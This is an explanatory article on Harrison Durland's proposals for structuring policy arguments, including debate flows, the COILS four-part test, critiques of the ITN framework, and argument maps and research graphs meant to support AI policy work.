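# Harrison Durland on argument mapping and policy analysis in AI risk debates

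## Background: policy debate, argument maps and the trouble with prose

Harrison Durland writes about how people should argue over public policy, and much of his work is about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. He publishes mainly on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He has 18 posts and 441 comments there, and some of his plainest statements are in the comments. He also comments on LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI. The Georgetown Security Studies Review (GSSR), a journal at Georgetown University, lists five articles by Durland. Earlier, he wrote for Ethos Debate, a coaching blog for school debaters.

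These are the main posts that carry a date or come close to one:

- March 21 and 28, 2018: two coaching posts in which Durland (2018) explained how to answer the claim that a plan will end in nuclear war.
- December 11, 2020 to February 12, 2021: a series in which Durland (2021) asked what competitive debate is for and how judges should settle disputes about its rules.
- April 18, 2021: a review for Ethos Debate of three possible debate topics, one of them AI.
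- May 10, 2022 or earlier: *The COILS Framework for Decision Analysis*, a short introduction to his four-part test for the pros and cons of a plan. He revised it on March 1, 2023.
- April 2023 or soon after: a memo on the theft of large AI models, which Durland shared on the EA Forum.

The order of the others is clear. *Introducing the Stock Issues Framework* was the first version of the four-part test on the EA Forum. A year later he published a long rewrite under the name TUILS, and then the COILS post. *Epistemic Maps for AI Debates* came before *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)*, where he mentions such maps as one of his past ideas. In the GSSR, he published *Complexity Demands Adaptation* first, then a piece on industrial policy, then *ARROS*, on scrutinising policy pros and cons, then one on whether AI can bring rigour to policy analysis and one on autonomous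 drones. The last two use images from DALL·E 3, so they probably date from autumn 2023, when OpenAI released it, or later.

### How policy debate works

Policy debate is a school and university contest in which one team, the affirmative, defends a specific plan for government action and the other, the negative, attacks it. A league announces one topic, called a resolution, for the whole season. NCFCA (2025), an American league, defines a resolution as the arguable assertion from which every debate of that style starts. Resolutions are broad, and each affirmative team picks its own plan within them. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* gives a typical timetable of four eight-minute constructive speeches, with three minutes of questions from the other side, and then four five-minute rebuttals. Judges are supposed to set aside what they already know and decide the round on what the debaters said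 in it.

AI became such a topic in 2021, when Stoa, an American league for home-schooled students, chose it for the 2021–2022 season. The resolution, listed in Stoa's *Past Resolutions*, was that the federal government "should substantially reform the use of Artificial Intelligence technology". Durland pointed out on the EA Forum that a few hundred high school students would now research and debate this for about nine months, and asked whether that was a chance for outreach. He had recommended the topic in his April review for Ethos Debate, ahead of tort law and election law, though he gave it only a B. He thought it was important but disliked the wording, which left unclear whether a proposal such as federal investment in AI companies would count as reforming the *use* of AI. He thought a team could argue that it did but might not persuade judges consistently, and he wished the league had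 simply written "policy". School debaters have since returned to the subject. The finalists in Ideastream's *2025 High School Debate Championship* (2025) debated whether developing artificial general intelligence is immoral, and Stoa's *Debate Resources* lists a spring 2027 topic on caution against innovation in regulating emerging technologies.

In policy debate, the case for any plan must answer a few standard questions, called the stock issues. Durland lists four in *Introducing the Stock Issues Framework*: inherency (how things stand without the plan), significance (how good or bad that is), feasibility (how far anyone can and will carry the plan out) and solvency (what the plan does once it is in force). He compares them to factors in a multiplication, so a plan nobody can carry out has no value, however large the problem is. Debate leagues differ over the list and the definitions (many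 add topicality, or whether the plan falls under the resolution), and in *The COILS Framework for Decision Analysis* he calls the theory "a bit of a mess".

The negative can also bring disadvantages, which are separate harms that the plan would cause. Debaters may make a dozen or more arguments within half an hour, and they keep track of them with a flow, which is a set of notes with one column for each speech, so that they can read each argument and its answers across the page. The flow below is from an invented round on Stoa's topic, in which the plan makes manufacturers of self-driving cars pay for crashes that their software causes. Stoa's *2021-2022 TP Resolution* suggested that debaters ask whether it would be better to see first what the states do, and one of the negative's answers comes from that question.

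| Affirmative: first speech | Negative: answer | Affirmative: reply |
|---|---|---|
| No federal rule says who pays when a self-driving car's software causes a crash. | The states are working on rules. Wait and see which ones succeed. | Until then a victim's rights depend on which side of a state line the crash happened. |
| If manufacturers have to pay, they will test more before they sell. | They will also sell later. If these cars drive better than people, every year of delay costs lives. | (no answer) |
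| Crashes of this kind already injure people. | There are few such cars, so there are few victims. | The number of cars is growing, and the injuries will grow with it. |

The empty cell marks a dropped argument, one that the other side never answered. By the usual convention, the judge now treats the point about delay as conceded, and the negative will spend its last speech on it. The point may still be false, and the affirmative may have had a good reply but run out of time. If the affirmative had written its reply as an essay, a fluent paragraph about state lines and another about the growing number of cars would have looked like a full defence. To notice the gap, a reader would have to go back to the negative's text, list its points and check each one against the reply.

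The convention that any unanswered point can win encourages teams in live rounds to make as many points as they can, as fast as they can, which debaters call spreading. After judging public school rounds in early 2018, Durland complained of spreading, generic evidence, and nuclear war scenarios that turned up "with absurd frequency". A written debate with no time limit removes some of this pressure, but someone still has to find the time to answer a long list of weak objections.

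### The ITN framework and argument maps

Effective altruists already have a standard checklist of their own, the ITN framework, a rule of thumb for choosing causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the size of the problem, tractability is how readily it yields to extra effort, and neglectedness is how little others are spending on it. One can write the three as a product:

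$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more funding}} \times \frac{\text{\% more funding}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

Suppose the world spends $10 million a year fighting a disease. Another $1 million increases funding by 10%. If that solves a further 2% of the problem, and solving each 1% saves 50 lives, the extra $1 million saves 100 lives.

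The equation is true of any problem because the middle terms cancel. Durland has this in mind when he calls ITN "a nice heuristic" that is not very rigorous "except when contorted into a definitional equation". His practical worry is that the factors change together. When new funders train staff and build laboratories, a field becomes less neglected, and the next dollar may then achieve more, although by the rule of thumb it should achieve less. He has also pointed to problems so neglected that a small first grant cannot cover the start-up costs. ITN ranks problem areas, but someone deciding whether to support a particular bill needs a test for the bill's claimed effects, and Durland designed TUILS and COILS to provide one.

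An argument map is a diagram or outline that shows claims and which of them support or oppose which. *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the simplest kind, in which software helps people split an argument into premises and a conclusion, and sceptics then mark the premise that is false or the step that does not follow. The blogger has watched a dozen such projects fail and thinks almost no real argument has this shape. Durland would concede much of this, since he finds most argument mapping ["way too formal/rigid"](#). He has in mind looser maps of short, linked claims in ordinary language.

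A map also differs from a flow in that it is organized by logic rather than by the order of the speeches, so one claim can be linked to several others. In the round above, "these cars drive better than people" is relevant to both the dispute about delay and the one about injuries. A debater has to write it in two rows of a flow, but on a map it is one box with two links.

### The trouble with prose

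Durland's proposals all start from the complaint that prose presents branching disputes in a single line. A claim might draw three objections, one of those might draw two replies, and a reply to the first objection may also weaken the third. Someone who has read five essays on a question often cannot tell which objections anyone has answered.

He makes the case at greatest length in the first of his Georgetown Security Studies Review articles, under the name "argument management". The article is about international relations and the study of war, including questions such as why democracies rarely fight one another and when the threat of sanctions deters an attack. Researchers in many natural sciences can settle disagreements with controlled experiments. Durland argues that experiments are powerful because they work as a checklist, a fixed procedure for testing rival explanations such as coincidence,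 reversed cause and effect, or a hidden third factor. Scholars of war have many variables and poor data, and they cannot impose sanctions at random, so they have to find the rival explanations themselves and weigh them in words.

The best objection to an argument may be buried in someone else's paper, or may have come up only in conversation between colleagues. An author who knows of it may still misstate it, forget it among twenty other points, run out of space, or dismiss it and address a weaker one. Durland doubts that professional norms can control this, because outsiders cannot easily tell an honest oversight from a deliberate omission. His example is "Rage Against the Machines", a peer-reviewed article by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson on whether mechanised armies do worse against insurgents. He values its dataset, but says that the data were too limited to test the counterarguments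 thoroughly and that its causal reasoning paid little attention to readily available objections.

Durland compares arguments to quantitative data, which researchers keep in structured datasets because human memory and running text handle numbers badly. He thinks the debate over the democratic peace may involve dozens or even hundreds of serious arguments, with several layers of replies, yet scholars still keep these in paragraphs. Bullet points help a little, but they cannot easily show a claim that applies to several branches at once. He suggests storing each argument as a separate item with labelled links to the others, much as the debate website Kialo does. A researcher who ignored a well-known objection to sanctions could then no longer claim not to have known about it.

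The comparison with datasets holds for storage but less well for analysis. A dataset is useful largely because software can compute with it. Durland grants that the mapping systems of the time could not reliably analyse or combine arguments as a statistics package analyses data, though language models have since eased that limit. Even a store of arguments that software could not analyse would let a reader look up whether anyone had answered a given point, and that narrower benefit is enough to address his complaint.

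Durland also considers other scholars' proposals. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt want more theory and less mechanical testing of hypotheses on thin data. Durland agrees with them about the data, but theorists also write in prose, so more theory would not solve that problem. Andrew Bennett recommends process tracing, which means following a causal chain step by step through a single case. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the researcher may still be unaware of the decisive objection. Durland's second proposal addresses this by having journals publish, alongside the fixed article, a living document to which critics and cited authors can attach replies. He expects the replies to become hard to follow unless someone also maps them.

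In a comment on the EA Forum, apparently prompted by an exchange about whether transformative AI would arrive by 2043, Durland called it "a bit crazy that we use this blobby comment thread" to organise disagreement. He wanted readers to be able to see which points had gone unrefuted, follow one branch without skimming the rest, and see each claim beside its answer. He thought a horizontal flow would do this, and that a simpler design might too, in which people reply to one block of a comment instead of the whole. When another user preferred the ordinary layout, he allowed that loose text is better for introductions and conclusions, and admitted that his years with debate notes might bias him. *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* applies the same complaint to AI policy research, where six paragraphs of criticism tend to draw seven paragraphs of response. He adds that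 engineers would not try to analyse a rocket without equations and dedicated models, though he accepts that such modelling may be impractical for softer questions.

One could measure how often prose hides an unanswered objection by checking a sample of papers against their critics. Durland instead offers one worked example and his own experience as a reader. He also cites no trial in which people with a map caught more dropped arguments than people with an essay, and he asks for such tests before anyone pushes a particular method. In the Georgetown Security Studies Review, he raises another doubt about his case, that if these reforms were good ideas they would probably have louder advocates by now. He had no room to answer it, and called the article "a patient of its own diagnosis".

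## A four-part test for the pros and cons of a policy

Durland's test applies to one claimed benefit or harm at a time, such as "this regulation would save 100 lives". The user splits the claim into four smaller claims and checks each one. If any of the four is false, the claimed benefit or harm does not exist, however strong the evidence for the other three.

### From the stock issues to COILS

Durland started with a checklist for whole plans, published in a mid-2017 post for Ethos Debate, with six questions about any decision: whether it is on topic, whether the plan is already in place, whether the present situation is bad, whether the plan would fix it, what harm it would do, and whether there is a better alternative. One of his favourite examples of people skipping a question was the proposal for a wall on the US border. Both sides argued about whether illegal immigration was harmful,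 but few people asked how much of it a wall would stop. He noted that some think tanks expected even a small reduction to pay for the wall. At Model UN conferences, he kept hearing proposals to monitor a conflict or open a dialogue when somebody was already doing so.

Durland's old list spread the case for a plan over several questions and put every harm under a single one. In his follow-up, which Ethos Debate dates to December 17, 2018, he applied the same questions separately to each advantage and each disadvantage. He treated alternatives as a kind of disadvantage, because choosing one plan can mean losing the chance of a better one. He dropped topicality, since he thinks it matters only because of the rules of the contest.

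He also separated feasibility from solvency. If a plan calls for airstrikes with more aircraft than the air force has, the strikes will not happen. Durland wanted to distinguish that failure from one where the strikes happen but achieve nothing.

Durland brought roughly this version to the EA Forum in 2020 as the stock issues framework. His TUILS post of April 8, 2021 renamed inherency to trajectory/uniqueness, feasibility to implementation, and solvency to linkage. He described the changes as mostly new names and wording, but the new wording also let one set of four questions cover both benefits and harms. The stock issues version began from an existing situation and its badness. That fits a benefit well, but a harm that the plan would cause is not yet part of any situation, so he had needed a second diagram with different labels for disadvantages. TUILS begins from an outcome, X, and compares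 the world with the plan to the world without it.

In COILS, "counterfactuality" replaced "trajectory/uniqueness". Durland still calls the name temporary, and he is looking for better labels for implementation and linkage.

### The four parts

| Part | For a claimed advantage | For a claimed disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuality | Without the plan, the good outcome would not happen, or not to the same extent. | Without the plan, the harm would not happen, or not to the same extent. |
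| Implementation | People can and will carry out the plan in the form its supporters describe. | The plan, as people will carry it out, contains the feature that does the harm. |
| Linkage | Once the plan is in force, the good outcome will happen. | Once the plan is in force, the harm will happen. |
| Significance | The outcome is good, and good enough to matter. | The outcome is bad, and bad enough to matter. |

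The two columns differ most in the implementation row. A critic might say that a new fire code will bankrupt old hotels, but if the code has a grandfather clause exempting existing buildings, the critic is describing a different plan.

Durland's fullest example is a proposal to fund a campaign for tighter tobacco controls in a developing country, to reduce deaths from smoking. A supporter might say that the campaign is likely to succeed because support for reform is growing. Under counterfactuality, the same fact counts against the campaign, since a reform with that much support may pass anyway, or other donors may pay for the campaign. Under implementation, one checks the budget, the timetable, and whether the country restricts foreign funding. Linkage has two steps here: how likely the campaign is to get the law signed, and how much the law would reduce deaths. Durland points out that the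 second step is itself a policy claim, so one can run the whole test again on it. Significance depends on how much better people's lives would be. If other environmental hazards are also making people ill, preventing a death from smoking may add fewer healthy years than the supporter assumes.

The test does not require any particular moral theory. Someone who thinks certain acts are wrong regardless of their results can state a disadvantage as "carrying out this plan involves doing X, and X is wrong".

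Durland claims that the four parts are together exhaustive and mostly do not overlap. In 2021 he thought, with moderate confidence, that the framework was more than 85% likely to be valid in this sense, except possibly for implementation and linkage. By "valid" he means that correct inputs give a correct answer. He contrasts the framework with the Eisenhower matrix, a popular grid for sorting tasks, which tells people to delegate whatever is urgent but unimportant, even if they have nobody to delegate to. *The COILS Framework for Decision Analysis* restates exhaustiveness as a claim that readers can try to disprove: any rebuttal of a claimed advantage or disadvantage must fall under at least one of the four parts. He is less sure that the parts never overlap.

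The claim that the four questions are exhaustive is fairly safe because it is close to a matter of logic. "This plan would cause X, and X is good" is true if X would not happen otherwise, the plan goes ahead in some form, X happens once it does, and X is good. But this does not show that people who use the four questions catch more mistakes than people who simply think hard. Durland treats usefulness as a separate claim. He put the chance that effective altruists would benefit from casually learning something like TUILS at above 75%. His confidence in that estimate was low because he had hardly discussed it with anyone outside policy debate and his years of practice coloured his view.

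### How the parts combine

Durland expects the test to help people notice assumptions behind arguments they already like, and to give them a common vocabulary for disagreement. To illustrate the vocabulary, he imagines someone telling a plan's supporter that it will do only half as much good as the supporter presumes. About a third of the problem will go away because of other decisions and trends, and the plan will fix only three quarters of what remains:

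$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Durland does not derive the multiplication, but one can check it by comparing the two worlds. Without the plan, 1/3 of the problem goes away. With the plan, that third still goes away, and so does three quarters of the other two thirds, which makes 5/6 in all. The effect of the plan is the difference:

$$\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4}\right) - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{5}{6} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

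The two methods agree only because "three quarters" is a share of the *remaining* problem. Durland's formal definition of linkage instead describes the whole state of the world once the plan is in force, which here is 5/6. Multiplying 2/3 by 5/6 gives 5/9, which is too high because it partly credits the plan with improvements that would have happened anyway. Field evidence can cause a similar mistake. If a before-and-after study found that a problem shrank by three quarters in total, and a third of it would have gone away regardless, one has to subtract rather than multiply, and the plan achieved 3/4 − 1/3, or 5/12.

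He leaves implementation out of his numbers, which amounts to assuming that the plan goes ahead as written. If the chance of that were only 60%, and the plan would otherwise do nothing, the expected benefit would fall from 1/2 to 3/10.

This also assumes that half the reduction brings half the benefit, which Durland warns is often false. If a pollutant harms people only above a certain concentration, a plan that gets halfway to the safe level may save nobody, while a plan that gets just below it may do nearly as much good as a complete clean-up. He has said that a rigorous version would need a product of functions, or nested functions, instead of a simple product. He has not worked one out because he is not a mathematician and sees the test mainly as a way to check assumptions.

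### An example: faster reports of AI incidents

New York's RAISE Act is a current example on which to try the test, though not one of Durland's. The payments news site The Paypers summarises the law in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 1, 2027, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Suppose a supporter says the law will let government learn of AI incidents sooner.

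The claim becomes much weaker at the counterfactuality step, because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's law will bring a company's report forward by 12 days if the company always waits for the deadline, but by only two days if it would have told California on the fifth day anyway. There may be no gain for the most urgent incidents, because SB 53 requires reports within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and a full comparison would include it.

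The supporter's claim that government will learn sooner is easier to defend if "government" means New York rather than just some government. Companies send their SB 53 reports to a California agency, so officials in New York might otherwise hear late or never.

As for implementation, New York has already opened registration for developers, but it is less certain that they will report fully. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers, and a company that wants to avoid reporting can interpret "critical" narrowly.

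Linkage is weaker than the deadlines suggest, because a company can't report an incident until someone there notices it. If staff take 60 days to discover that someone has stolen a model, the new deadline cuts the total delay from 75 days to 63. Significance depends on what officials do with the extra time. They might warn other developers before the same thieves reach them, but if nobody reads the report for a month, the earlier deadline achieves nothing. This leaves a narrower claim, that New York officials will hear up to 12 days sooner, and occasionally more, about incidents that companies recognise and admit.

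An opponent of the law might claim as a disadvantage that engineers will have to write reports when they should be fixing the fault. But California would require them to write most of the report anyway, so the only harm New York adds is that they must do it in the first three days.

### Why Durland does not use ITN for decisions

ITN ranks problem areas, and Durland thinks most of its faults come from using facts about problems to guide decisions without examining those decisions directly.

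Other writers give examples of Durland's two worries about neglectedness: start-up costs can use up a small first grant, and money can achieve more as a field becomes more crowded. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes finding almost untouched problems in animal welfare, such as baitfish and rodents bred as food for pet snakes. He first saw the neglect as an advantage but later decided it was also a drawback, partly because whoever starts has no earlier knowledge to build on. Donny Feng argues that more money still helps in the crowded field of solar power, because each further investment helps build the grid storage, charging stations and other industries that make earlier investments more valuable.

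One proposed fix for ITN is to measure how neglected solutions are, rather than problems. Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, point out that preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter attracts hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but only a small fraction goes to research on food that people could produce without sunlight. Durland commented on the post that this fix was "just a band-aid solution". He considers ITN a heuristic for broad cause areas that is "invalid (or prone to mislead, or inefficient)" for specific decisions.

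COILS has no separate entry for neglect. What other people are already doing comes under counterfactuality, because they might produce the same result without the plan. Whether an extra dollar does more or less than the last one comes under linkage, and the user has to estimate it for each case. This is more accurate in principle but takes more work and requires a definite plan. Another commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gave a good reason to keep ITN for some purposes. Someone planning a career over ten or twenty years can usefully aim at a cause but not at one particular solution, because the best solutions will change in that time. It is sensible to use ITN to choose a field and COILS to choose between jobs or bills within it, which is compatible with Durland's own view of ITN.

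### Objections and his replies

A reader of the COILS post asked where unintended consequences fit. If someone accepts that a plan will cause X and that X is good, but replies that it will also cause something worse, which of the four parts are they disputing? Durland answered that they are disputing none of them. The side effect is a separate disadvantage with its own four parts, and the claim about X stands. This answer is consistent, and it keeps the list of parts exhaustive by narrowing what counts as a rebuttal. In practice, though, the test helps people examine a list of pros and cons but not write one. Someone who applies the four COILS questions to a plan's advertised benefits will never reach the subjects of harms and alternatives, while the 2017 checklist included a question about each.

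Adding up the surviving claims can also count the same benefit twice. In an example Durland added in February 2023, a supporter says that a plan will save $1 billion a year and, separately, that it will create 10,000 jobs, when the jobs are a result of the savings. Each claim might pass the test, but counting both would inflate the total. Durland suggested that one might treat the overlap as a fault in significance, but could see why others would find that shaky. His firmer position is that one should test either a single argument or all the plan's effects together, and should not expect the single tests to add up to a verdict.

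The test also cannot settle how to weigh one value against another, such as a loss of privacy against $100 million in extra costs. Durland revised the COILS post in March 2023 to make clear that he had not designed the test for that. In many policy disputes, both sides roughly agree on what a plan would do but disagree about which effect matters more. The four questions can help them find that disagreement but not resolve it.

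The longest exchange was about the line between implementation and linkage, between Durland and a debater named Joe Piroch in the comments at Ethos Debate. Piroch thought that good debaters already covered implementation by objecting to vague plans, and that the US government nearly always has the means to do what a plan requires. He added that even a vague plan for an airstrike would cost money and kill people, so a lack of detail removes few disadvantages. Durland agreed that vague plans can have effects, but said every argument needs a premise connecting the plan on paper to what people will actually do, even if debaters usually leave it unstated because nobody disputes it.

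The boundary between implementation and linkage depends on how the plan is worded. In the tobacco example, passage of the law comes under linkage if the plan is to fund a campaign, but under implementation if the plan is the law itself. Durland advises against fussing over the exact line, which seems right for a discussion in words. The line matters once someone uses numbers, because a person who enters the same 50% chance of passage under both headings will end up with 25%.

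Durland worries most about the objection that a good idea of this kind should have caught on already. He offers three tentative replies: ITN was also available long before anyone formalised it, something like COILS probably exists under other names, and a shared vocabulary may be worth learning only once enough people use it. He also counts the popularity of the stock issues among debaters as some evidence for COILS, but this is weak evidence about policy work because debaters need categories that a judge can follow in a timed round.

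### How readers responded

Durland's 2020 post on stock issues drew no comments at first, which surprised him because he had expected at least some criticism. A few months later he asked for feedback in his quick takes on the EA Forum, where he posts as Marcel2. One reader replied at length, and felt that Durland was selling a shiny new framework instead of explaining it and that remarks about his own thinking buried the useful content. On substance, the reader could not tell whether to put a number on inherency, where diminishing returns came in, or what to do when the parts overlapped. Durland accepted much of this and promised a better version.

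TUILS addressed some of these points, but it was long. One commenter gave it 9/10 for content and 3/10 for clarity. The commenter particularly liked the attention to implementation, which people with a superficial knowledge of ITN easily miss, and was disappointed that others had voted the post down without saying why. In May 2022 another reader liked the summary of the four questions in one of Durland's comments but gave up on the full post because of its length. Durland replied that few of his posts lost so many readers so quickly.

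Durland wrote the COILS post in response, and left out the worked examples to keep it short. Two readers then asked for one, and he pasted the tobacco case into the comments. He later reported that the shorter post did not seem to have attracted any more interest than the long one. Apart from the question about unintended consequences, these readers said little about whether the four parts are exhaustive, so few have answered his request to find a gap.

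## Maps of arguments and research for AI policy

COILS deals with one claim at a time, but Durland has also proposed several ways to store all the claims in a dispute over AI policy. These range from using an existing debate website to building a shared network of policy proposals, arguments and open questions, which he started and then set aside.

### Kialo and the flow layout

A debate on Kialo starts with one claim at the top of a tree. Users add short pros and cons beneath it, then pros and cons beneath those, for as many levels as they like. They need no formal logic, and they can link a claim to a second branch where it also matters. One of the policies Durland wanted to examine would regulate interpretability, meaning how well people can work out what goes on inside an AI model. A small tree about it might look like this:

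- The United States should require developers to explain how their models reach decisions.
  - Pro: Inspectors could catch a model that deceives its users.
    - Con: Researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does.
  - Con: The research needed to comply would also help developers build more powerful models.

A reader can see at once that nobody has answered the last point.

Writing as marcel2 in *marcel2's quick takes*, Durland wondered why effective altruists hardly used Kialo. He searched the EA Forum for the site's name and found only a few minor comments, all at least two years old. He also set up a sample Kialo discussion for people who run effective altruism groups. He suggested that they meet there for one to three days a month, in what he called "epistemic jam sessions", to work on questions such as how to recruit at less prestigious universities.

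Durland's proposal to lay out forum comments as a flow came from the thread about transformative AI by 2043. The critic in that thread made several separate criticisms, and Durland pointed out that each could have started its own row. Another user suggested having an AI convert existing threads, since people would adopt the layout more readily if the debate was already there. Durland had tried language models on similar tasks but not on this one, and said he would try. The user who preferred ordinary comments was also a debater, and reported that other debaters expected a flow to feel contrived and to produce badly structured arguments, though both sides relied only on personal experience.

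### Epistemic maps

Durland likes Kialo but finds it too narrow for research, because every entry has to be a pro or a con. Users have no natural way to record that two studies relied on the same dataset. He wanted a network that could also hold studies, datasets and authors, with labels on the links such as "relies on" or "contradicts". He called this an epistemic map and listed the features it should have:

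1. Users can start anywhere and need not arrange everything under one central topic.
2. Every link has a label that states the relationship.
3. An item can be a claim, an observation, a dataset, a study or a person.
4. Simple if-then rules let the software flag claims that depend on a discredited one.
5. Researchers can share and merge their maps. Each dataset, study and author therefore needs a standard identifier, so that two maps citing the Global Terrorism Database join up at that point.
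6. Preferably, one link can connect more than two items.

He found no program with even the first four. Several, including Semantica Pro and Carnegie Mellon University's ORA, had everything up to the if-then rules.

For an internship project, Durland used an old free version of Semantica Pro to map published research on whether poverty leads to terrorism. He presented the result as a toy model, so it shows what such a map looks like but not whether it helps anyone. He wished he had the if-then rules in a later project on prediction markets, where he had come across a study with an arguably flawed experiment and a surprising result. About 50 to 100 other studies had cited it, and a few used experiments based on it.

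An invented dispute over whether AI developers should need a government licence shows how the rules would work. Suppose someone discovers that a study of licensing in other industries surveyed only companies that had complained about delays.

| Item on the map | What it rests on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study: licensing delays new products by six months | A survey of companies | Flawed |
| Licences would delay new AI models by six months | The study | Needs review |
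| Chinese developers are less than six months behind | Test scores | No flag |
| Licences would let Chinese developers take the lead | The six-month delay and the Chinese developers' position | Needs review |
| Congress should reject licences | Chinese developers taking the lead | Needs review |
| A licence would cost each developer $2 million | Company accounts | No flag |

The software flags three claims, including one about Congress whose author may never have heard of the study. A flagged claim may still be true, since other evidence might show the same six-month delay. The claim about Chinese developers taking the lead depends on both the delay and the small gap. Two separate links would make these look like independent reasons, which shows why Durland wanted links between more than two items.

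On a large map, the same rule could produce too many flags. If every claim supports three others, a flawed study sets off 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 flags within four steps. Someone would have to decide which to check first, so the map would also need to record how much each claim depends on the one before it.

Durland expected researchers to be the main users and to translate what they found for policymakers. He also thought a map would expose gaps, such as a claim that many papers assume but nobody has tested. One forum reader asked how a map could be simple enough to give an overview and still detailed enough to guide decisions. Durland agreed this was difficult and suggested that some maps might record only plain facts, such as a study's data source and method.

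### The research graph

The research graph was Durland's version of the epistemic map for AI policy. He wanted it to help the AI safety community decide whether to support, oppose or ignore proposals such as restrictions on AI collaboration between the United States and China. His draft in *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* has nodes for claims, policy proposals, research questions and "reality variables", which are features of the world that can change. Policymakers could start from one question, such as whether to support interpretability rules, and open the points beneath it as in a collapsible outline, without having to read the network itself.

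Durland imagined a researcher who studies interpretability rules and needs to know how they would affect competition with China. The researcher would normally have to read about trade, great-power relations and foreign regulation without knowing which parts matter. If others had graphed the main findings and open questions, the researcher could skim one or two ordinary reviews and then go to the relevant part of the graph. Durland thought it plausible that this would save more than half the time a literature review takes.

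He did not test this guess, and it leaves out the time needed to build the graph. If a review takes 40 hours and the graph saves 20, a graph that took 400 hours to build breaks even after 20 reviews, or later if people have to keep it up to date. Durland wanted to keep the cost down with a "librarian corps" of about 20 interns and junior researchers, with at most one full-time senior person overseeing them. He thought this would also give work to newcomers who could not find a mentor.

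He built the draft in ORA-Lite, a free version of ORA. It was good enough for experiments, but it did not let several people edit a graph at once, and he thought the final tool would have to be easier to use. He later exported the graph to Kumu, a website where anyone could browse it.

Durland worked on the project for one to two months and applied for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The fund turned him down. He wrote that he would normally have carried on, but after years of projects that "nobody cared about" he no longer trusted his judgment about which were worthwhile. He published a summary anyway, because the graph was partly meant to stop unpublished research from going to waste. One commenter congratulated him, half seriously, on leaving a field that had consumed "many years of brilliant lives" for marginal results.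 Others have continued with related ideas, and *A Full Epistemic Stack* calls for shared tools for checking, comparing and debating claims.

### Labelled links or numbers

When Durland first described epistemic maps, a member of the MTAIR team asked whether their project was what he had in mind. Durland said it was one of the closest he had seen, but that its links mostly meant "X influences Y". He wanted to record that two claims were inconsistent, or that a study had reached a certain conclusion.

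David Manheim, who also worked on MTAIR, replied that arguments about AI often matter because of what they imply about dates. Suppose someone compares computers with the brain and argues that they are already powerful enough for AI. A critic answers that training an AI is more like evolving a brain than running one, and that computers powerful enough for that are 30 years away. A third person says that engineers need less computing power because they can aim directly at their goal, which evolution could not do. Labelled links would show who is answering whom, but a forecaster also needs to know how many years each point adds or removes.

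MTAIR used Analytica, a program that can take an estimate such as "progress will be 50% faster, give or take 5%" and calculate its consequences. Manheim admitted Analytica represented conflicting models poorly. He was interested in collaborating, but said the team had to choose some tool or it might still be debating preliminaries when superintelligence arrived. Durland agreed that the lack of numbers in his own software was a serious defect.

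He nevertheless left probability estimates for later when he designed the research graph. Projects like MTAIR need many contributors, and he worried that asking for probabilities at the start would put people off. A graph of arguments could be useful to readers sooner, and someone could add estimates once enough people were using it. This order makes sense for a reader who wants to know whether anyone has answered an objection, but it is less useful to a grantmaker choosing between two risks, who gets no estimate until the second stage.

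### Objections and evidence

People who heard about Durland's interest in maps often referred him to a discouraging report by Leverage Research, which tested argument mapping in the early 2010s and published its findings in 2020. He answered it around March 2023 in *Response to Leverage's research report on "argument mapping"*. His main complaint was that Leverage had looked at whether maps brought participants to a consensus and paid little attention to onlookers. Participants may have staked their reputations on a view, while an onlooker such as a policymaker or grantmaker is still undecided and only wants to know whether one side ever answered an objection. Onlookers can also put pressure on participants. Durland imagines an old guild of shipbuilders that no experiment will persuade. Merchants who can see that a rival design is better can take their money elsewhere without waiting for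 the guild to agree.

He also objected that Leverage was looking for a gain of 10 to 100 times, when he thought even a 10% improvement in AI policy research would be enormously valuable. He is right that a method can fail Leverage's test and still be worth using, though this gives no reason to think that maps achieve a 10% improvement. He added that Leverage had relied too much on formal logic, had tried maps on vague topics such as whether the world needs saving, and had left Kialo out of a long list of software. He did not consider these points conclusive, and admitted that he had partly skimmed the report.

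Leverage also concluded that good maps need highly skilled contributors. Durland attributed that need to the formal methods Leverage had used. If Leverage was right, the corps of interns in Durland's plan could not build the research graph.

The best results for argument maps come from teaching. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy 2003) reported that students taught with computer-based mapping gained more than three times as much in critical thinking as students taught with other methods. The maps often showed where students had gone wrong, such as by treating a premise that only supports another as a separate reason. The encyclopedia entry *Argument map* cites a meta-analysis by Alvarez, which found that courses of this kind produced gains of around 0.70 standard deviations. These effects are large, but they concern students who practise making maps. Durland needs evidence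 that busy readers learn more from a map somebody else has made, and his looser maps would not force anyone to sort premises so carefully.

Soon after his first article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, Durland asked on the EA Forum and LessWrong why people who care about reasoning so rarely use argument maps. One EA Forum reader who had tried Kialo complained that writers there cannot slant a discussion or get credit for restating a point well, so they have little reason to contribute. The reader added that entries are short and lack citations, some claims attract many objections while obvious arguments are missing, and the votes hardly help readers see which points matter. The reader also thought that beginners would benefit most from a map but care least about the details. A more favourable reader, replying to *Why is argument mapping not more common in EA/rationality* on LessWrong,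 had once expected Wikipedia to develop a debate platform and had never heard of Kialo.

An epistemic map would address the lack of citations because it includes studies as items. Durland wanted to give the work to interns because the map would not solve the shortage of willing writers.

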